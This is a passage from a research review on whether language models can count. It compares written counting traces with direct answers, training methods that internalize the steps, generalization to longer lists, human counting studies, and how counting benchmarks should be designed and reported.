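Matching the model's written list to the original is harder when items repeat, as in Gemma 2 2B's array of numbers. One reasonable rule is to choose the match that needs the fewest changes. If the model skipped five non-targets, that makes five changes. If it instead invented the third 2 in a row, it must also have skipped six numbers, including a real 2, which makes seven. For a long row of a's, no rule can identify which a is missing from a list that is one short, because skipping the first a and stopping before the last produce identical text.

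If the list is numbered, the grader should compare each number with the one the model wrote before it, not with the true running count. Suppose a model numbers ten correct cities 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on to 11. Seven of its numbers differ from the true count, but the only wrong step is the jump from 3 to 5, because every later number follows correctly from the one before. The grader should then check the stated total against both the last number in the list and the true count. An answer of 11 would match the list but be wrong, while an answer of 10 would be correct but not match the list.

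## Can training make written counting unnecessary?

Writing out a count uses tokens and gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so it would be useful if training could teach the model to answer reliably without it. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) explains that written steps show a model how to solve the problem during training and give it somewhere to keep intermediate results afterwards. A model that answers directly can still benefit from having trained on written steps, but it has to answer without writing down intermediate results.

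### The same training, with and without lists

Written lists made a large difference for two small transformers that Shan and colleagues trained. The one that wrote a list scored 95%, while the one that didn't scored 21%. Each model had about 12.7 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps on 1.28 million examples from the same source. The test had 100 passages, ten for each count from 1 to 10, so guessing would score about 10%.

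The direct model seems to have failed to form a good count, rather than formed one and failed to express it. From the direct model's hidden state at the answer position, a classifier could identify the total only 24% of the time, barely more often than the model gave the right answer. For the other model, with a correct list in place, the classifier was right 99% of the time. A different kind of classifier might have done better on the direct model.

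Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the gap could change with another random start. Both models were trained on the same number of examples, but the list-writing model could learn from every listed character, while the direct model got little more than one number per passage. The experiment therefore shows that lists make this task easier to learn, but not that a model can later drop them, because the better model still wrote its list in the test.

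### Practice within a conversation

Xue and colleagues tried to improve direct answers through practice. Each of seven models played ten games in one conversation with the trace switched off. Each game had 20 letters and a new pair of target letters, and the model could wait for the next letter or answer early. After each game, the researchers told the model only whether its answer was correct. Earlier letters, answers and feedback stayed in the conversation.

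The direct answers got worse over the ten games. On average, the models gave the correct letter less probability, yet their choices became more confident. The last letter also influenced the answer more in the final three games than in the first three. As the conversation grew, a smaller share of attention went to the current game's letters, and a larger part of that share went to the newest letter.

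This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so some of the decline could come from greater confidence rather than more wrong answers. The amount of feedback and the length of the conversation also increased together with every game, so their effects are hard to separate.

Feedback in a conversation adds text to the model's input but doesn't change its parameters, so the model starts the next conversation unchanged. Training changes the parameters to make the right output more likely, usually over thousands or millions of examples. Ten verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" also provide very little information, and they don't show which letters the model neglected. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and McClelland, 2025) found that models can generalize differently from the same information depending on whether it is in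 the prompt or in the training data. We can therefore infer little from the ten games about what training could do.

### Training the direct answer

Training on direct answers can work well for small counts. Garcia trained the adjustment to Qwen3-8B's attention layers only on counting animals in three runs. Accuracy reached 94.5% to 97.0%, compared with 7.2% for the unmodified model on the same test.

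But all of those counts were between 1 and 9, and training may only have taught the model to output a count it already had internally. That would not be enough for long rows of identical items, where Dai and Fan found no exact internal count. When they shifted the internal count at every item on rows beyond a model's counting capacity, the answer moved by no more than a tenth of the shift. To improve direct answers on such rows, training would have to make the internal count more accurate, and probably also make the answer depend on it more.

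Letter counting gives a similar result. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) trained GPT-4o to count the r's in one set of words and tested it on another. The training improved its counts on the new words, and some of the improvement carried over to other letters, so the model can't simply have memorized an answer for each training word. But few words contain more than three or four copies of a letter, so a test on words can't show whether the model could count thirty copies.

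### Removing the steps gradually

Deng and colleagues start with a model that writes every step, then take the steps away during training. Let x be the question, z(1), …, z(m) the tokens of the written steps and y the answer. Training first raises the probability of

z(1), z(2), …, z(m), y given x.

After s tokens have gone, it raises the probability of

z(s+1), …, z(m), y given x.

In the main experiments, s grew by eight tokens with each pass through the training data. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left. For a count such as "r 1, r 2, r 3, total 3", the model would at some stage have to start with "r 2", having already accounted for the first r in its hidden states. Eventually it would have to start with the total.

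Deng and colleagues tested multiplication rather than counting. With this method, GPT-2 Small, an old model with only 12 layers, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. After ordinary training on direct answers, the same model got none of the nine-digit problems right and only 1% of the five-digit ones. An earlier paper, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to predict the hidden states of another that wrote out its steps, and reached 10% on five-digit numbers.

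The process is fragile, though. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed. Removing 16 tokens at a time instead of eight also made training fail on seven-digit numbers. With 11-digit numbers, the model never learned to multiply with all of its steps removed. Each test used numbers of a single length, so we can't tell from the 99% whether the model had learned multiplication in general.

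Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, applied the method to something much closer to counting. Their counter adds each new number x(t+1) to the current total q(t) and returns to zero after n − 1:

q(t+1) = (q(t) + x(t+1)) mod n.

The models read 15, 20 or 25 numbers and had to give the final total. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Four-layer transformers failed when trained on only the final total, but succeeded when trained on every running total. When the researchers then removed the running totals one at a time, many models still gave the right answer directly.

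These direct counters were less reliable on unusual sequences. The researchers also tested sequences of the same length in which the numbers came from a different mix, one that skewed their sum. Models that wrote out the totals did almost as well on these as on ordinary sequences, but far fewer of the direct models succeeded. In the two runs that the researchers plotted, accuracy on the skewed sequences fell further as more steps were removed. The direct models had probably learned a shortcut that works on typical sequences. They had not memorized their answers, because there were far more possible sequences than training examples.

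Tsilivis and colleagues found that some models with a single layer succeeded, so each missing step does not need its own layer. For the same number of parameters, wide models generally did better than deep ones. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer model that does rely on depth, but with far fewer layers than items. It learned to tell whether the number of ones among 16 relevant digits was odd or even. Each layer combined results in pairs, reducing 16 values to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. L layers of this kind can cover 2^L digits, so depth alone need not stop a large model from counting long lists. This model did have some extra room for computation, because the training replaced the written steps with blanks.

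Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to tell odd from even with written steps and then answer directly for every input of the trained length. In the proof, the part of the network that turns a sum into "odd" or "even" is correct from the start. The trained models had to learn the equivalent part, and the researchers think this is the main reason the models did badly on unusual sequences.

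In another experiment, the researchers mixed examples with traces of every length and included a hint about how long each answer should be. A single model could then learn to answer directly without losing the ability to write out the whole count. This would be useful in practice because the written count could be used to check the direct answer.

### Hidden steps instead of written ones

A model can also keep the steps without writing them as text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. Like a recurrent network, a transformer could then in principle pass a running count from one step to the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to train such a model. Coconut replaces written steps with hidden ones in stages, and CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into hidden states.

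Latent reasoning reduces the text a model writes but still takes several passes, so a correct count from such a model would not show that one pass is enough. It may still help with long inputs. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a model with recurrent hidden states handled longer state-tracking problems better than one that wrote its steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that latent models also did best on search problems beyond the training range. Neither result measures how well a model counts the items in a list.

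Hidden steps are also harder to interpret than written ones. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites earlier studies in which removing the hidden steps from Coconut or CODI had little effect on accuracy, especially on logic problems. A model trained to count in hidden steps might therefore be getting its total some other way.

### Counting beyond the training lengths

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, asked whether a transformer that has learned to count to 50 can go on to 51. They trained models with one, two or four layers on rows of a's. At each a, the model had to count directly, giving the number seen so far without reading its earlier answers.

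A model can't be expected to answer "51" if that number never appeared in its training, so the researchers tried several ways of introducing the numbers up to 100. In every case, training included at most 50 a's in a row. The table shows how accurately four-layer models then counted from 51 to 100. Each range covers five ways of representing position, and each score is the best from five runs.

| How training introduced the larger numbers | Accuracy on 51–100 |
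|---|---|
| The model also recited the numbers from 1 to 100 | 0% |
| The model also counted b's, up to 100 of them | 69–100% |
| The count could start from a number other than zero | 46–99% |

In the first result, the models could recite the numbers perfectly, including 51 after 50, but they could not connect "51" with a row of 51 a's. This may be part of why written counting helps, since a model that has just written "50" can get the next number by reciting the sequence.

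Counting b's helped because it trained the models directly on larger quantities, and they could often apply this to a's. Starting the count from other numbers was a harder test. A row might begin at 40 and reach 80 after 40 a's, so training included the larger numbers but never more than 50 items. Only the four-layer model with rotary position encoding came close to a perfect score, at 98.9%.

Even that model had not learned to count without limit. After training on 50 items, its accuracy fell to 22.1% when the test went up to 200. After training on 25 items, it was 11.4% on the same test. Rotary encoding also failed at counting modulo 10, where two other encodings scored 100%. By contrast, older single-layer recurrent networks got every answer right when the count started from other numbers. Some newer recurrent designs did much worse, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee the result.

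### What a higher direct score could mean

If training improves a model's direct answers, the model may have memorized them, learned to count within the range of its training, or learned a general way to count. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with other tests, but not by measuring accuracy on familiar lists.

| Test, with no written or hidden steps | Memorized answers | Counter limited to its training | General counter |
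|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from the training data | Right | Right | Right |
| New lists of the same kind and length | Mostly wrong | Right | Right |
| Same length, unusual mix of items | Mostly wrong | Often wrong | Right |
| Much longer lists | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The adjusted Qwen3-8B and the GPT-4o trained on r's did well on new examples, so they had learned more than a set of answers. Tsilivis and colleagues' direct counters also did well on new examples, but many of them did poorly on the unusual mixes. Chang and Bisk's best transformer looked like a general counter on inputs twice as long as those it trained on, but its results at four times the training length made clear that it wasn't one.

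A model can fail a test on longer lists for reasons other than counting. It may never have seen the larger numbers, so Chang and Bisk introduced them separately. It may also never have seen an item so far into a text. They therefore numbered the positions in each training row from a random starting point, to give the model experience with later positions.

Xue and colleagues suggest measuring both a model's accuracy on new sequences and lengths and how much each letter affects its answer, before and after training. If training had produced a real counter, every letter should affect the answer equally. If the last few letters still had the most influence, higher accuracy would probably mean that the test sequences happened to suit the model's shortcut.

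## What would show that a model has a counting skill?

Researchers can agree on how accurately a model counts and still disagree about whether it has a counting skill. Some would credit the skill to any model that lists and numbers items correctly, because people count that way too. Others would require the model to answer reliably without writing out the count. Researchers could also credit the skill to the model together with the text it writes, and then any claim about the skill should describe both.

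### How people count

In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel set out the principles behind counting. Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, summarize three of them: each item gets exactly one number, the numbers always come in the same order, and the last number gives the total. None of these principles requires silent counting. A child who points and says "one, two, three" follows them, and so does a model that writes "r 1, r 2, r 3. Total: 3".

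Adults also seem to need an aid to count exactly. *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) tested 14 adult speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no word for any exact number, even "one". Each person had to lay out as many balloons as the experimenter had spools of thread. They were right in 54 of 56 trials when the spools stayed in view in a parallel line, but in only 24 of 56 when the experimenter hid the spools behind a folder. Nine of them also watched the spools drop one by one into an opaque cup, and they were right in 12 of 36 trials. They understood that the numbers had to match exactly, but without number words they had trouble remembering an exact number once the spools were out of sight.

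People who know number words have similar trouble if they can't use them. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, report that English speakers who aren't allowed to count match objects much as the Pirahã do. Nonverbal aids can also help. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes research in which Australian children whose languages lack words for large exact numbers used spatial strategies and did as well as English-speaking children.

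This is good evidence that counting with an aid is still counting. But performing the steps of counting isn't enough, as Karen Wynn's studies of young children showed in the early 1990s. According to Le Corre and colleagues, she found that children know the exact meaning of only the first few numbers for about a year after they memorize a short list of them. When asked for five toys, they may hand over some other number and insist that it is right, or count "1, 2, 5" so that the last word fits the request. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) add that even when an adult tells these children to count, they don't use the result to correct the set. Chang and Bisk's small transformers had a similar gap between reciting numbers and counting with them.

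Le Corre and colleagues tested whether the children understood counting but found Wynn's tasks too demanding. They gave the same children easier tasks as well, and with a few exceptions, those who failed the hard tasks also failed the easy ones. Language models, by contrast, often fail when they answer directly and succeed when they can write. The argument that a hard test hides a real ability therefore has more support for models than it had for these children.

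### Does the text do the counting?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make this argument for language models in general. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. They compare a model that has to answer directly to a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it immediately with pen and paper. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a person doing multiplication follows the same rules with or without a pencil, but needs the paper to hold the partial results.

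Whether a model has a counting skill depends largely on what counts as "ideal conditions". Paper only stores results that a person has worked out, and a trace is similar because the model produces every number in it. A calculator works out the results itself, as a Python interpreter does for a model.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, go further and argue that external records can be part of thinking. They say that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when part of it happens outside. In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries and uses as other people use memory. They consider the objection that real cognitive resources must be portable, and reply that reliable availability is what matters. They add that we already accept counting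 on fingers as cognitive.

A trace partly meets this standard. The model can use it throughout a reply, but a developer can switch it off, and a new conversation normally starts without it.

Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that relying on something doesn't make it part of your thinking. Nerve cells make muscles contract but aren't part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa also argue that cognition must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. A written "3" gets its meaning from convention, so on their view a trace would be a tool rather than part of the model's thinking.

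We don't have to settle this dispute to decide whether a model can count. Someone who needs a pencil for long multiplication can still multiply, whether or not the pencil is part of their mind. The objection is more useful as a warning against crediting the model with someone else's work. If a user supplies a finished numbered list, the model only has to copy the last number.

### The case for direct answers

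Xue and colleagues argue that an intelligent system should not need long deliberation for an operation as simple and common as counting. It should do most of the computation once, during learning, and need little when it counts later. A model that counts in a trace repeats the full computation every time, because writing the trace doesn't change its parameters.

This is a good reason to want reliable direct counting, but a weaker reason to say that a model without it can't count. Xue and colleagues say that people and animals do this kind of counting automatically, but they ran no human experiment, and the Pirahã results suggest that people estimate when they have no aid.

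Estimating would often be enough for their task, which only asks which of two letters is more common. In the cup test, the Pirahã speakers' answers had a standard deviation of about 21% of the true number. Suppose there were 22 E's and 18 H's, and someone estimated both numbers with independent, normally distributed errors of that size. The standard deviation of the difference would be about 6, so they would correctly choose E about 75% of the time without an exact count.

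Dai and Fan give a different reason to study counts that a model doesn't write down. They suggest that counting identical items measures a "silent" capacity to keep track of a whole task when no part of the text records its current state. A model might need this capacity for long projects in which every step affects what it should do next.

Dai and Fan's main evidence is a correlation between counting capacity and time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability. They found it by screening 66 benchmarks, and it held up when they corrected for the number of comparisons. But it isn't clear that counting capacity improves predictions of time horizon. Adding it to a general capability index raised the share of variance explained by an estimated 0.06, with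 a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.30.

They also tested whether other tasks use up the capacity for counting. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell to 67% of its usual value when the model also had to follow a chain of links between words. Control tasks of similar length had much less effect. But in each of the two models tested, only one type of extra task had a clearly distinct effect.

Dai and Fan acknowledge that their hypothesis leaves it unclear why a silent capacity should limit AI agents, which can write notes as they work. Perhaps an agent has to combine all its notes in a single forward pass at each step, which would limit how many it can use. Researchers could test this by varying the length of the notes. If the hypothesis is right, direct counting measures an important ability, but a different one from carrying out a written count.

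### Describing the model and its text together

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ability that a model lacks on its own may appear once the model is part of a larger system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that external aids often change the task itself. A written list, for example, replaces one question about the whole input with many small questions about what comes next.

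*The Library Theorem* (2026) studies models with an external store of information. It treats the model and the store together as a different cognitive system, but only if the model consults the store. By this standard, a model that picks its total first and then writes a list to match is still answering directly. Shan and colleagues' erasure tests are evidence that Qwen3-8B uses its list.

A claim about the combined system can be very specific. For example, it can give Qwen3-8B's accuracy when writing unnumbered lists of city records, along with the number of records in each passage. People who disagree about the word "skill" can all accept such a claim. But we could describe a model with a Python interpreter in the same way, so we also need to say which part does the counting. We also can't infer from the claim how the model would do on other lists.

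### Five tests of written counting

The counting principles and the research on children suggest five ways to test whether a model can do more than produce a familiar kind of list. The model should not have access to tools in any of these tests.

A model with a counting skill should begin counting when a problem requires it, even if nobody mentions counting. A researcher could test this by giving it a guest list and asking whether 23 chairs are enough. The children Wynn studied could recite numbers long before they used them to solve such problems. The researcher also has to know what instructions the model has received, because a system prompt like the one Anthropic gave Claude in October 2024 may be the reason it writes a numbered list.

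**New items and longer lists.** Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a huge table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, but a model that had learned a general method could be, even if it isn't the method people use. As with direct answers, researchers should try unusual mixtures of items and longer lists, and could add invented words. It would be unfair to expect perfect accuracy at every length, since people lose their place too. But if a model can count 40 city names but not 40 invented ones, its method is probably not very general.

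If a model has a counting skill, its total should follow from the list it writes, but the two can also match because the model habitually repeats the last number. Wynn asked children "how many?" after they had counted. Those who understood counting repeated their last number after 84% of correct counts and only 28% of incorrect ones. The other children repeated it equally often in both cases. Researchers could likewise compare how often a model repeats its last number after correct and incorrect counts.

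**Finding planted errors.** Gelman and her colleagues had children watch a puppet count, and even some three-year-olds knew that its answer was wrong when it had skipped an object or counted one twice. A model could likewise check a written count against the original list. Some of the counts should be correct, because otherwise a model that always objects would get a perfect score. One simple measure is

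(share of faulty counts rejected) − (share of correct counts rejected).

A model that rejects 90% of faulty counts and 60% of correct ones scores 0.3. A model that rejects 70% of faulty counts and 5% of correct ones scores 0.65, even though it misses more errors.

Xue and colleagues propose a related experiment that gives the model accurate running counts along with the original letters. Comparing this with equally long but uninformative text would show how much having the counts helps the model, separately from its ability to produce them.

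**Knowing when to write.** People can recognize up to about four objects without counting them, and a model may not need to write out a very short list either. Writing is worthwhile when

p(written) − p(direct) > c × (extra tokens),

where each p is the chance of a correct answer and c is the accuracy we would give up to save one token. Suppose c is 0.0001 and a written count takes 200 extra tokens, so it has to raise accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Going from 99% to 100% on three items would not justify the cost, but going from 30% to 95% on ten would. Researchers can measure both accuracies by controlling whether the model writes, then let it choose for itself. On a list too long for either method, it should say that it can offer only an estimate.

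### What a counting benchmark measures

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A counting benchmark also has to specify whether "counting" means direct answers, written counts or both, even though the term seems easier to define than "reasoning".

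*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence for validity. The most relevant here is response-process evidence. Unlike a correct total alone, it shows whether test takers arrive at their answers in the way the test assumes.

A benchmark that allows traces measures the whole written procedure, including whether the model uses it. One that forbids them measures direct answers, but also whether the model follows the instruction to give only a number. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such format requirements separately. If the trace is hidden, an outsider may not know which of these abilities the score reflects. Reported token counts help, but Dai and Fan warn that outsiders can't inspect the hidden prompts of commercial services or how those services count reasoning tokens. This matters mainly to people studying how models count, rather than to those who only want correct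 totals.

The lengths of the lists in a test can change a score just as much. If a test has one list of each length, a model that is always right up to 50 items and always wrong beyond that would score 100% on lengths 1 to 50, 50% on lengths 1 to 100 and 25% on lengths 1 to 200. Accuracy at each length is therefore more informative than an average.

A report on a counting benchmark should therefore disclose at least the following.

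| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Items, separators and exact prompt | Changing only the separator can greatly change how many items a model can count |
| Accuracy at each count, and the score from always giving the most common answer | If most counts are small, always answering "1" can score well |
| Reasoning setting, any visible working and reasoning tokens used | Some models count in their visible replies with reasoning off |
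| Tools and known system instructions | A program may do the counting, or a prompt may tell the model how to count |
| Output limit and number of unfinished replies | A reply that runs out of space is a different failure from a wrong total |
| How the grader finds the answer | It could mistake a number in the list for the total |
| Separate scores for lists and totals | A wrong list can still lead to the right total |
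| Number of trials and margin of error | Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |

Ideally, researchers would also publish every question and reply, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes for AI evaluations in general. Dai and Fan released their raw records for all 205 models, so other researchers can regrade the answers or apply a different definition of counting without rerunning the tests.
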